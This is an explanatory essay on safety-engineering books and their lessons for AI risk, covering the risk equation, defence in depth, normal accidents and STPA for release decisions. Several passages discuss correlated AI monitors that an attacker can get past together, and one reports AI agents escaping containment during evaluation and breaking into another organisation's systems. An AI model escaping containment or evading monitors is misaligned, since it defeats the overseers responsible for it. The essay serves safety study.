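# Perrow, Leveson and Taleb as background reading for AI safety

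## Who recommends these books, and why to people working on AI?

Safety engineering is the study of how systems cause harm and how to design and run them to cause less of it. The field developed around aircraft, missiles, chemical plants and nuclear reactors. Some researchers now treat AI safety as a branch of it, and they recommend that newcomers read Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* and Nassim Nicholas Taleb's *The Black Swan*, none of which is about AI.

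Perrow was a sociologist of organisations who wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) in response to the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Leveson is an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Her 2011 book responds to the problem, as Alex Groce of Northern Arizona University explains in a review, that the traditional search for a root cause does not go far enough to explain accidents. Taleb traded options before writing books about probability. He wrote *The Black Swan* (2007) to criticise the statistics that forecasters, especially in finance, use to measure risk, which leave almost no room for extreme events.

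### The reading list and the course

The recommendation comes chiefly from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco. Its director, the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks, wrote the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025), which has a chapter on safety engineering. Section 4.9.1, "Recommended Reading", lists four books: Leveson's, the 1999 edition of Perrow's, *The Black Swan*, and Taleb's later *Antifragile* (2012), which is about things that improve under shocks. The section does not explain what to read each book for. On the textbook's website, Hendrycks (2024) adds a fifth item, the only one about AI on either list. It is the Responsible Scaling Policy of the AI developer Anthropic, which ties the company's safeguards to the growing capability of its models.

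Anyone who reads the chapter gets a summary of the books' ideas. Hendrycks spends about two pages on Perrow's theory (more if you include the debate it started), three on Leveson's and nearly twenty on rare, extreme events.

CAIS also teaches this material in Intro to ML Safety, an online course for people with a background in machine learning (ML). Hendrycks designed it, and students on the summer 2022 programme described in *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program* tried it out. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* describes a unit of three lectures, then called "Hazard Analysis" and later renamed "Safety Engineering". The lecture on risk decomposition splits risk into hazards, exposure to them and vulnerability to them. Another covers several models of how accidents happen, comparing them and their relevance to AI. The lecture on black swans covers unprecedented extreme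 events and heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are common enough to dominate the total.

None of the three books is on the course's eight-week syllabus. In the week on safety engineering, students watch the lectures, answer written questions on risk models and choose between required readings on the prospect of an AI takeover and on ways of fooling reading-comprehension software. Older accident research appears only in the optional material, which includes video summaries of *The Black Swan* and *Antifragile*, a paper from Leveson's group that criticises Perrow, and a recorded introduction to Leveson's accident model, STAMP.

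The syllabus is undated, but it includes *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a CAIS paper from June 2023, so it dates from that month or later. That rules out the run CAIS advertised as *Intro to ML Safety (Spring 2023)*, which ended on 21 April. The syllabus more likely belongs to the *Intro to ML Safety Virtual Program*, which ran from 12 June to 14 August, although the advertisement doesn't give the year. A commenter on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, did recall that the course had recommended Leveson's book, which a lecturer may have mentioned.

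Leveson also has readers in AI safety who did not discover her work through CAIS. The writer of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI alignment research, read *Engineering a Safer World* on the advice of the AI researcher Joshua Achiam and enjoyed it. MIT OpenCourseWare's reading list for MIT's system safety course lists the book as a free download from MIT Press.

### Hazards and the risk equation

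Perrow, Leveson and Taleb all disagree with an older way of thinking about risk, and their books are easier to follow for readers who know it. The older approach starts from the hazard, a state or condition of a system that can lead to harm. People can often remove a hazard before it causes an accident. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a study of what AI developers have failed to learn from past disasters, also relies on this distinction between hazards and accidents. Hendrycks gives the example of a shark, which poses no risk if nobody goes into the water. One hazard for an AI system is a change that makes its surroundings unlike those it learned in, because its behaviour there is hard to predict.

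The classic risk equation turns hazards into a quantity:

Risk = Σ P(h) × severity(h), summed over every hazard h

P(h) is the probability that hazard h leads to an accident, and severity(h) is the harm the accident would do. A volcano that is sure to erupt in an empty region poses little risk, and so does a dormant one beside a city. For AI, Hendrycks concludes that evidence that a system *could* seize control of a power grid bears only on severity, so estimating the risk also requires the probability that the system would try.

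A longer version of the equation multiplies each term by how much contact people have with the hazard (exposure) and how badly it harms them (vulnerability). On a slippery floor, exposure rises with the number of people who walk across it, and vulnerability rises with how frail their bones are. Some versions also divide by the ability to recover afterwards. For an event that nobody could recover from, such as human extinction, that ability goes to zero, so the calculated risk grows without limit. Hendrycks uses the longer equation to sort research and doesn't present it as rigorous mathematics. Making AI systems robust against attack lowers vulnerability, monitoring them lowers exposure, and making them controllable lowers the probability and severity of the hazard itself.

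Taleb's objection to ordinary risk estimates begins with the fact that the total can depend mostly on the probability the analyst knows least about. Suppose an AI product has a 1-in-10 chance each year of causing $1 million of damage and a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $10 billion. The small failure adds $100,000 a year to the expected loss, and the catastrophe adds $1 million. Nobody can check a figure like 1 in 10,000 against experience with a new technology. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the total is $10.1 million a year instead of $1.1 million, and nearly all of it comes from the catastrophe.

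### Accidents as chains of failures

To use the equation, an analyst needs a list of hazards and some idea of how each could cause an accident. Traditional methods are based on a component-failure model, in which an accident is a chain of events that starts when a part or a person fails. Among these methods, Hendrycks describes the Swiss cheese model, the bow tie model and fault tree analysis.

In the Swiss cheese model, each safeguard is a slice of cheese and its weaknesses are the holes. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. Adding slices or shrinking holes makes that less likely. This is the argument for defence in depth, which means layering several imperfect safeguards instead of relying on one.

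Hendrycks applies the idea to an AI system with three layers. Extra training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. An "artificial conscience" steers it away from actions that would lower people's wellbeing. A "watchdog" monitors it after release for signs of misbehaviour. If each layer stops nine in ten of the dangers that reach it, then out of 10,000 dangers, 1,000 get past the training, 100 past the conscience and 10 past the watchdog, which is a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Engineers call this three "nines" of reliability. The number of nines is k = −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the probability of success, so a p of 0.999 gives k = 3. Each further layer of the same quality adds one more nine.

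The multiplication works only if each layer still catches nine in ten of what the earlier layers missed. A request that gets past the model may also get past a watchdog that runs on a similar model, and in the worst case all 1,000 get through. Refusal training screens what users ask for, while the conscience and the watchdog deal with what the model does, so only those two layers guard against a danger that begins in the model's own pursuit of a goal.

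The bow tie model places an accident at the knot, with safeguards that make it less likely on the left and safeguards that limit the damage on the right. For a climber who might fall, chalk on the hands goes on the left and a padded floor on the right. In Hendrycks's example of an AI that might exploit a flaw in its stated goal, limits on the system's power go on the left and tools for spotting odd behaviour go on the right.

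Fault tree analysis works backwards from an unwanted outcome. The analyst works out what could cause it, then repeats the step for each cause until the branches end in events that someone can prevent. Sometimes any one of several causes is enough, as when a mechanical or electrical fault stops a pump. Other outcomes need several causes at once. A fire needs fuel, oxygen and heat, so removing any one of them prevents it.

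*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) points out that component failures are still the more common kind of accident, and these methods work well for many machines. They work worst for sociotechnical systems, which consist of a technology and the people, organisations and rules that build and run it. Hendrycks gives several reasons why chains of failures describe these systems badly.

An accident can happen even when every part works. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably because the touchdown sensors in its legs picked up the jolt of the legs unfolding. The software took this for a landing and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The sensors, legs and software all worked as their designers had intended, so a search for broken parts would have found none.

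Causes can also form a loop. Advertisements at the top of a page get more clicks because of their position, so a program that ranks them by clicks can keep a poor one in first place indefinitely if it makes too little allowance for this. No single event causes the error. In other cases, the individual events hardly matter. If guests at a packed party keep spilling drinks, a bigger room would do more good than speaking to each clumsy guest.

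Perrow, Leveson and Taleb each reject a different assumption behind these methods. Perrow argues that in some systems, failures will eventually combine in ways nobody foresaw, whatever safeguards the operators add. Leveson treats an accident as a loss of control over the whole system, which can happen even when every component works properly. Taleb argues that probabilities based on past records are a poor guide to the events that do most of the damage.

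CAIS still makes some use of the older models. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* presents the Swiss cheese model as a sound design principle, with layers such as information security and red teaming (having people attack a system to find its weaknesses). In the textbook, Hendrycks still teaches defence in depth, but reports that safety engineers largely regard component-failure models as simplistic and out of date. *Unsafe at any AUC* counts Swiss cheese among the ideas that safety science has moved beyond, because it treats failure as random. These positions can largely be reconciled, since a developer can sensibly add safeguards without believing that accidents happen only when random holes line up. It is much harder to defend multiplying the layers' failure rates together and trusting the result.

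### Why CAIS borrows from other industries

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) give the fullest reasons in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, a risk that could permanently cut off humanity's prospects. They complain that people who worry about such risks from AI have relied on a half-formed kind of hazard analysis, when other industries have had better tools for decades. In their view, these "time-tested" concepts have let dozens of industries run dangerous systems without catastrophes. They cite Leveson and Perrow in support, but Perrow is an odd source for this claim, because his book argues that catastrophes in some of those industries are bound to happen. The concepts are old and widely used, but the recommended writers disagree about how much they have improved safety.

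Hendrycks and Mazeika also argue that if accidents have many diffuse causes, it is a mistake to require every safety project to show a direct link to a disaster it would prevent. Work that makes safety features cheaper, improves monitoring or strengthens a company's safety culture may do as much good as work with such a link. This seems right, but without a direct link it is harder to tell whether a project helps a little or not at all.

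*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* compares AI with nuclear reactors, which have had serious accidents even though their physics is well understood and engineers test their components to extremes. AI developers have no comparable theory of what they build. While cleaning up code, researchers at OpenAI accidentally flipped the sign of the reward they were using to train a model to write helpful, uplifting text, and overnight the model learned to produce hateful and sexually explicit text instead. The paper argues that developers should expect accidents and concentrate on keeping them from growing into catastrophes. The comparison is a good reason to expect accidents with AI, but a weaker reason to think the nuclear industry's remedies will carry over, since many of them depend on the understanding that AI developers lack.

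Hendrycks opens the chapter on safety engineering by warning that safety measures copied from aircraft or nuclear weapons could mislead AI developers or leave gaps, and he later says the same of rockets and power plants. CAIS likewise says in its course that it is unclear how far AI safety resembles the safety of cars, planes or software. It looks to older fields for general lessons that have held up in many industries, including information security and defence, where people face intelligent opponents.

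AI companies resemble airlines and space agencies most closely as organisations, because they too have managers, deadlines, budgets and staff who may or may not speak up. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) examine the organisational patterns that came before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, the Three Mile Island accident and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They argue that AI developers face the same patterns however capable their systems become, and conclude that a company can carry out all its safety procedures in full and still cause a catastrophe.

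## What does Normal Accidents teach, and does it describe AI?

At Three Mile Island, the operators mostly did what they had learned to do in an emergency, and this made the accident worse. Perrow built *Normal Accidents* around that case. He argues that some technologies will produce such accidents no matter how good the staff and procedures are.

### Three Mile Island

The reactor had two loops of water. One carried heat out of the core under high pressure and passed it to the other, where water boiled into steam that drove the turbine. In Perrow's account, which Dick Piccard (2011) summarises in *Book Review*, four failures combined within thirteen seconds.

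The pumps in the second loop stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked from a seal and set off a false signal. Emergency pumps started, but someone had closed their valves during maintenance two days earlier, so they moved no water. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have shown the valves were closed, and the operators took eight minutes to find out. Meanwhile the reactor shut itself down. A core keeps giving off heat for days after shutdown, and the pressure rose until a relief valve opened to let coolant out. The valve then stuck open, but a light on the control panel indicated that it had closed, because the light registered only the command to close and not the valve's position.

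Over the next 140 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of coolant drained away. Other pumps had begun forcing in the cold water that the core needed. But the plant had no gauge for the water level in the core, and the operators were watching a connected tank that seemed to be filling up. They had been trained to believe that a full tank could let shock waves break the pipes, so they cut the flow. More than half the core melted. In a later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow says that someone who arrived about two hours into the accident saved the rest of the core.

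A presidential commission put most of the blame for the Three Mile Island accident on the operators. Perrow (1981), in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, objects that they had to decide whether to cut the flow of cooling water before anyone could know that cutting it was wrong. Operators at a similar reactor in Ohio had made the same choice eighteen months earlier, but avoided a serious accident because their plant was running at about 9% of capacity. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which built the Three Mile Island reactor, then urged the company to warn its customers, but their memo had still not been answered when the accident happened. The company sent out the warning afterwards, but within months the new instructions proved dangerous at another plant, and the industry went back to something closer to the old ones.

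### Complexity and coupling

Perrow considered this a normal accident, in which several failures interact in a way that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot understand in time. He called such accidents normal because the possibility is built into the system, not because they happen often. "It is normal for us to die," he wrote, "but we only do it once." American nuclear plants reported roughly 3,000 safety events a year. Perrow guessed that a tenth of these were accidents and that 5 to 10% of the accidents were normal ones, which comes to 15 to 30 a year.

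Two properties make a system prone to normal accidents. The first is interactive complexity. Interactions are linear if they follow an expected order or if operators can see them happening, and complex if they are unplanned or hidden. An assembly line can have many parts and still be linear. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is more complex, because a fault in the heat exchanger disrupts both stages and operators see the two sets of symptoms mixed together. Hendrycks defines complexity as a large number of interactions, so someone who reads only his textbook could mistake any big system for a complex one in Perrow's sense.

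The second property is tight coupling. In a tightly coupled system the process can't wait, the steps come in a fixed order, there is only one way to get the result, and there is little slack in supplies or staff. Perrow placed real technologies on a chart of the two properties:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
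| **Loose coupling** | Post offices, most manufacturing | Universities, research and development firms |

A dam break is easy to understand but can't be stopped once it starts. Problems at a university are often unexpected, but there is time to fix them, for example by finding a substitute for an absent teacher or reversing a bad decision. Only systems in the top right corner of Perrow's chart both fail in unexpected ways and leave little time to respond.

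Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled also need two incompatible kinds of control. Because they are complex, control should be decentralised, since only the people closest to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. But tight coupling leaves no time to confer, and only the people at the top can see the whole system, so control should also be centralised. Perrow doubted that any organisation could do both.

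If better management can't remove the danger, someone has to decide which technologies are worth having. Perrow weighed each one's potential for catastrophe against the cost of the alternatives. He would abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, restrict some shipping and DNA research, and tolerate but improve chemical plants, air traffic control and mining. He didn't judge by complexity and coupling alone, since he rated chemical plants as complex and tightly coupled, like nuclear plants, but would keep them.

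Hendrycks takes a milder lesson from the theory: manage the risk to make accidents rarer and less severe, for example by making designs simpler and more intuitive. In that account, he doesn't mention giving up a technology. Applying Perrow's approach to AI would mean asking, for each use, whether the danger is worth it when people could do the job some other way.

### Why backups disappoint

Engineers often guard against failure by adding a backup. Suppose two independent safeguards each fail 1% of the time. They fail together once in 10,000 uses (0.01 × 0.01). Now add a shared cause, such as a power cut, that disables both once in 1,000 uses. The chance of joint failure becomes

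0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0011

or 11 in 10,000, about eleven times as high. A third safeguard of the same quality would hardly help if the power cut disables that one too. The chance would fall only from 1.1 to 1.0 in 1,000, when a truly independent safeguard with no shared cause would have made joint failure a hundred times rarer.

*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines on a flight out of Miami because mechanics had left the same seals off each one.

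An AI watchdog that runs on a model like the one it checks has the same problem. An attacker who finds a request that gets past both can use it every time, so the developer has to test the two models together. About 3,000 random tests without a joint failure give 95% confidence that the joint failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, but they give no assurance against an attacker, who doesn't choose requests at random. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, recommends combining models of different kinds, which helps to the extent that they make different mistakes.

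Safeguards can also cause accidents. Engineers had added a piece of zirconium to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety feature. In 1966 it broke off, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown.

### Can good organisations avoid accidents?

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers answered Perrow by studying organisations that run dangerous technology with few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers, air traffic control and power grids. Dietterich lists five practices that they found in these high-reliability organisations:

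- Preoccupation with failure: staff report every mistake and near miss, and treat a long quiet spell as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough.
- Reluctance to simplify: people with different backgrounds offer competing explanations of anything odd.
- Sensitivity to operations: a small group always keeps track of what the system is doing and why.
- Commitment to resilience: teams rehearse surprises and practise improvising.
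- Under-specification of structures: decisions go to whoever has the expertise, and anyone can halt operations.

The last practice looks like an answer to Perrow's dilemma about control. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing. But Dulac and colleagues point out that this decision is simple and goes only one way, since junior sailors can't order a landing to go ahead. In a tightly coupled system, people who act alone on partial information can cause an accident.

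Some of these organisations have had several near misses, but these don't settle the dispute. Hendrycks notes that both sides can cite them, as proof either that safeguards worked or that the organisations were lucky. Perrow has evidence for the role of luck. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. Other conditions for a disaster, such as an unfavourable wind direction and a crowd of people nearby, happened to be missing.

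A more damaging objection is that the model organisations had an easier job. La Porte and a colleague themselves described staff who knew almost everything technical about their work, and Dulac and colleagues say that air traffic control had hardly changed in 30 years. Air traffic control is also loosely coupled by design, because wide gaps between aircraft leave time to correct mistakes. By contrast, NASA's space shuttle had a little over 4,000 components ranked as most critical, and it flew with waivers for unresolved problems on more than 3,000 of them.

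AI developers are closer to the shuttle programme. They release new models every few months and can't fully explain how the old ones work. They can still copy habits such as reporting near misses, but they have no good reason to expect an aircraft carrier's results. Dietterich concludes that nobody should use AI where the surrounding organisation cannot be highly reliable. When police in South Wales tried face recognition at 15 events, it picked out 234 wanted people and raised 2,451 false alarms. An officer with a body camera facing someone who may be armed could not check each alarm the way officers at a desk could.

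### What the critics say about Perrow

Dulac and colleagues accept that complexity and coupling raise risk but find Perrow too pessimistic. They think he treats backups as the only engineering remedy, when engineers can also remove a hazard, substitute safer materials or loosen the coupling. Engineers also don't have to foresee every accident. Shipbuilders can provide lifeboats without knowing what might sink the ship. This is a good argument against despair, but Perrow's position is closer to theirs than it suggests. *Accidents, Normal* includes redesign for simplicity and slack among the remedies. They actually disagree about whether owners will pay for such redesign, since complex, tightly coupled designs are usually more efficient.

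Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, is harsher. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, he argues that the concepts are vague, that the theory covers very few accidents and that it offers little help with policy. In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), he also claims that even Perrow's main example was a management failure, in particular a failure to pass on information.

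The unanswered memo at Babcock & Wilcox seems to support Hopkins. Perrow had already replied in 1981 that the memo stands out only in hindsight. Utilities were sending the regulator some 2,000 event reports a year, and no operator could have remembered them all. This explains why people missed the warning, but it doesn't show that a better-run company would have missed it too. In response to the charge that his theory is vague, Perrow cites a 1999 study by Wolf and Berniker that measured complexity and coupling in the petroleum industry and that he thinks supported the theory.

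Perrow largely concedes that the theory covers few accidents. In *Accidents, Normal*, he does not count Bhopal, Chernobyl or the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* as normal accidents, and attributes all three to large, avoidable mistakes by managers, designers and workers. Anyone who wants to prevent such disasters needs an account of how organisations come to make these mistakes.

### Do AI companies drift as NASA and Boeing did?

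The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed one such account from the *Challenger* disaster. In what she called the normalisation of deviance, people break a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and after enough repetitions the breach becomes the new norm, without anyone having to be reckless. On earlier flights, engineers had found erosion in the rubber seals of the shuttle's booster rockets, and each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. NASA had once required proof that a launch was safe, but by then the engineers had to prove that it was unsafe. Managers overruled them, and all seven astronauts died.

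Barkett and colleagues find four causes of this kind of drift. Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, and past success gives false assurance. Divisions within an organisation keep bad news from the people who could act on it. Outside oversight also weakens, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX, where Boeing employees did much of the safety certification on the regulator's behalf. Boeing gave a piece of flight software more and more power to push the plane's nose down while letting it depend on a single sensor. Two of the planes then crashed, in 2018 and 2019.

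They argue that all four causes are at work in AI companies, which race their rivals, take each release without a catastrophe as evidence that the next will be safe, and write and enforce their own safety policies. They admit this isn't proof. Staff resignations and rewritten policies could equally be signs of companies learning as they go. AI failures are harder to inspect than a worn seal, and AI companies talk about these risks far more than NASA or Boeing did. The authors also chose their three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so the cases can't show how often drift ends in disaster. Perrow makes the same complaint about accident investigations, which rarely look at plants that had the same faults but no accident.

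They suggest checking whether changes to companies' safety policies follow new safety findings, which would be a sign of learning, or competitors' moves, which would be a sign of drift.

### Which AI systems fit the theory?

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, made an early attempt to apply Perrow to AI, and warned that technologies which spread quickly or face strong competition can disrupt regulation that used to work. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* turned the theory into a checklist. It scores coupling and complexity from 1 to 5, along with how soon an AI's output takes effect, how well people can see what is going on and how easily they can correct it. Williams and Yampolskiy concede that the line between linear and complex is "ultimately subjective", so Hopkins's complaint about vagueness still stands.

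Most modern AI is complex in Perrow's sense, because nobody can fully trace how a large model gets from input to output. How tightly coupled it is depends on what people connect it to. An assistant that drafts letters is loosely coupled, since the user can throw a letter away and the company can bring back last month's model. Automated share trading is tightly coupled, because losses can mount before anyone notices. An AI agent that changes settings on live servers without waiting for approval is tightly coupled too.

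Coupling can also tighten without any change to the software. An AI system is easy to switch off while staff can still do its work themselves, but this gets harder as they lose practice or leave. A developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, and withdrawing a model doesn't undo what it did elsewhere. For example, according to an OpenAI report cited by Barkett and colleagues, AI agents under evaluation escaped their containment in July 2026 and broke into another organisation's live systems.

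Withdrawing an update doesn't always undo its effects either. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals and banks. The company withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. The outage fits Perrow's warning about safety measures that cause trouble. It wasn't an AI failure, but an AI agent that could update software on that many machines would be coupled to them just as tightly. The computer failures at the turn of the year 2000, by contrast, stayed separate, which Perrow found reassuring.

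For companies that can still choose how tightly to couple their systems, Barkett and colleagues recommend releasing AI in stages, with rules fixed in advance for when to roll it back. Each new stage should require positive evidence of safety, and the people who can halt a release should not answer to those who want to ship it. This would restore the burden of proof that NASA had reversed. Staged release only works if harm shows up before the next stage begins and the company can still undo it.

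### What to read

The 1999 edition is the best one to read because its afterword covers Bhopal, *Challenger* and Chernobyl. Chapter 1 recounts the Three Mile Island accident, chapter 3 explains complexity and coupling, and chapter 9 gives Perrow's verdicts on which technologies to keep. The chapters in between are industry case studies, and a reader interested mainly in AI can skip most of them. A reader with only an hour can read *Accidents, Normal*, which covers the theory, including Perrow's later doubts, in six pages.

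## What does Engineering a Safer World teach, and does its method work for AI?

Perrow thought some systems could not be made safe. Leveson is more hopeful because she thinks engineers have been working on the wrong problem. In *Engineering a Safer World*, she argues that they try to stop parts from breaking, but many modern accidents happen when every part is working.

### Reliability is not safety

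A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it doesn't cause losses such as deaths or wrecked equipment. The Mars Polar Lander had reliable parts and still crashed, probably because its design counted the jolt of the legs unfolding as a landing. Better sensors probably wouldn't have prevented the crash, because they would have picked up the same jolt.

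Making a part more reliable can make an accident worse. A tank made of stronger steel is less likely to burst, but if it holds water at a higher pressure, a burst will do more damage. An unreliable machine can also be safe, like a car that won't start and so won't run anyone over.

AI developers run into the same problem when they treat a good test score as proof of safety. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes a program that chose which American patients should get extra care. It used the cost of each person's treatment as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients spend less on care than white patients with the same conditions, so the program underestimated their needs, and predicting costs more accurately would not have helped.

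### Why Leveson distrusts root causes

In December 1995, American Airlines Flight 965 was descending towards Cali, Colombia, when air traffic control cleared it to fly to a beacon called Rozo. The pilots' paper chart labelled the beacon "R". One of the pilots entered R into the flight computer, which brought up a list of beacons that didn't include Rozo. The pilot picked the first one, presumably expecting the nearest beacon to be listed first. The plane turned towards the wrong beacon and hit a mountain, killing 159 people.

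The accident investigators blamed the pilots for planning badly, losing track of the terrain and not going back to basic radio navigation when the computer became confusing. Leveson points out that the computer used different names from the chart and had stopped displaying the points along the route. The courts later held the software manufacturer 17% liable. She considers that finding unusual because investigators usually trace events back only until they find a person who did something unexpected.

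Where investigators stop looking for causes depends more on them than on the accident. In one report that Leveson quotes, investigators found no clear reason why staff took 31 minutes to respond to a gas alarm, except that earlier alarms had turned out to be minor leaks. That *is* a clear reason, and it suggests fixing the alarm rather than telling staff to pay more attention.

*Unsafe at any AUC* finds that people also blame the operator when AI fails. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle, after its software failed to recognise her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, although people who only watch a machine tend to lose concentration. Putting a "human in the loop" may therefore add little safety while giving the company a convenient person to blame.

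Leveson wants to abolish blame but keep responsibility. She wants a dedicated safety team, since people can easily neglect a duty that everyone shares.

### How STAMP explains accidents

Her alternative to the chain of failures is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It treats an accident as a failure to enforce a safety constraint, a limit on a system's behaviour that must hold to prevent harm. One constraint for the lander was that its engines had to keep running until it reached the ground.

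The people, organisations and machines that enforce such constraints form a hierarchy called the control structure. In aviation, regulators certify aircraft, airline managers set schedules and training, pilots fly the plane and the autopilot moves its control surfaces. Commands pass down the hierarchy and feedback passes up.

*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024), an article for the computing association USENIX, lists four things that any controller needs: a goal, a way to act, a way to observe what is happening, and a model of what it controls. Leveson calls the last a process model, and many accidents happen because it is wrong. The lander's software registered a landing while the craft was still in the air. The misleading valve light at Three Mile Island also gave the operators a wrong process model.

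Google had an outage of this kind in 2021. An automatic program reduces the computing quota of any service that uses less than its share. It received a usage figure that was far too low for one critical service, and calculated a new quota well below what the service needed. Engineers had built in a delay of several weeks so that someone could step in, but nobody received notice of the pending cut. The cut caused a significant outage, even though the program had worked as designed. Google could have prevented the outage at any time in those weeks if anyone had known the system was in a hazardous state.

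Control structures also weaken over time. Staff find quicker ways to work, conditions change, and managers relax the rules after a long period without accidents, much as Vaughan described at NASA. Leveson wants controls against this drift. Her model for this is SUBSAFE, the programme the US Navy set up after losing the submarine USS *Thresher* in 1963. Everyone in the programme periodically watches a video about the loss to remind them why their work matters. The Navy has lost one submarine since, USS *Scorpion*, after cutting safety-critical work from its overhaul to get it back to sea sooner.

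### Using STPA to decide on a release

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the method based on STAMP for finding hazards before they cause an accident. Suppose an AI developer's managers must decide whether to release a model, and later whether to withdraw it.

The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. One loss is serious harm to people outside the company, and one hazard is a model in public use that deceives people or goes beyond the tasks they authorised. The analysts then restate the hazard as a safety constraint, which is that the company must keep such a model out of public use and quickly withdraw any that gets through.

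The second step is to draw the control structure. Managers can order engineers to release the model, hold it back or withdraw it. Test results, monitoring logs and user complaints go back to the managers. The company's board and outside regulators are above the managers and need their own feedback.

If pre-release tests show that the model often deceives people, and managers see the results and cancel the release, the control structure has worked as it should. But one good decision doesn't show how often the tests miss a dangerous model.

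In the third step, the analysts ask how each command could be unsafe. A controller can fail to give a needed command, give a wrong one, give a command at the wrong time, or end it too soon or too late.

| | Release the model | Withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Not given** | Managers hold back a model that would fix a dangerous flaw in the current one | Managers leave a model in use after learning that it harms people |
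| **Given wrongly** | Managers release a model that deceives its users | Managers withdraw a sound model that hospitals rely on |
| **Mistimed** | The release comes before the tests are finished | The withdrawal comes after most of the harm |
| **Wrong duration** | A limited trial ends before problems have time to appear | The model comes back before engineers have fixed it |

The table is useful because it includes caution among the commands that can go wrong. A checklist that covered only whether the model was ready would miss most of the right-hand column.

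The last step is to work out loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe command could come about or how a safe one could fail to take effect. Falzone and Treynor Sloss sort these into four types. Suppose a harmful model stays in use:

- The managers know about the harm, but a rival is about to launch and no rule obliges them to withdraw.
- The managers don't know, because support staff have treated each complaint as a separate customer's problem.
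- The managers order a withdrawal, but the order never reaches a partner company that also sells the model.
- Everyone receives the order, but agents that customers have already started keep running.

Each scenario needs a different remedy. A better safety test would not help with any of these four.

Regulators depend on feedback too, and the law limits how late it can arrive. From January 2027, large developers in New York will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). California allows 15 days. If a model keeps harming 1,000 people a day after the company discovers the problem, it will harm about 3,000 by New York's deadline and 15,000 by California's. Neither deadline helps with harm that the company hasn't noticed. Leveson warns that safety standards can take years to change, and would rather have company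 managers take responsibility than wait for government to step in.

### Does STPA find more than older methods?

The most encouraging evidence comes from Google. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, cites a pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects. Knowing about these defects earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". Falzone and Treynor Sloss add that later analyses took weeks of an engineer's time each and found hundreds of scenarios.

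These are good results for little work, but it is easier to see how an incident could have been prevented after it has happened. Google also did not have a second team spend the same five months using an older method for comparison. John Thomas, one of the pilot's two authors, also wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, came closer to a fair test. They divided 21 students into three groups, and each group analyzed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system, using a different method for each. The methods were STPA, fault trees, and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists the ways each part can fail and scores how much each failure matters.

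| | Share of all safety requirements reported | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| **STPA** | 44% | 116 minutes |
| **FMEA** | 33% | 94 minutes |
| **Fault trees** | 23% | 88 minutes |

STPA did best but took longest. Per minute of work, its lead over FMEA shrinks from about 36% to about 10%. The percentages are shares of the requirements the students wrote down, because nobody knew how many there were to find. A long list of minor requirements would score higher than a short list of vital ones. STPA also covered more types of requirement, but the researchers took some of those types from Leveson's book.

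Other comparisons disagree. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) applied FMEA to a system that brakes a car to avoid a collision, and got results similar to those of an STPA that Sulaman and others had published in 2014. This is weak evidence too, because it covers one system and the teams overlapped. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* rates STPA above functional hazard analysis, another older method. Leveson and colleagues found that STPA caught hazards in an aircraft's brakes that the industry's standard process had missed, but they were testing their own method.

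None of these studies gave independent experts equal time with each method and then checked which hazards turned out to matter, and none compared the methods on a modern AI model. Some readers complain that Leveson overstates STPA's superiority, since the oil and gas industry takes safety very seriously and has largely kept its older methods. That complaint seems fair. The evidence supports trying STPA alongside other methods, but not yet replacing them.

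### What AI practitioners made of it

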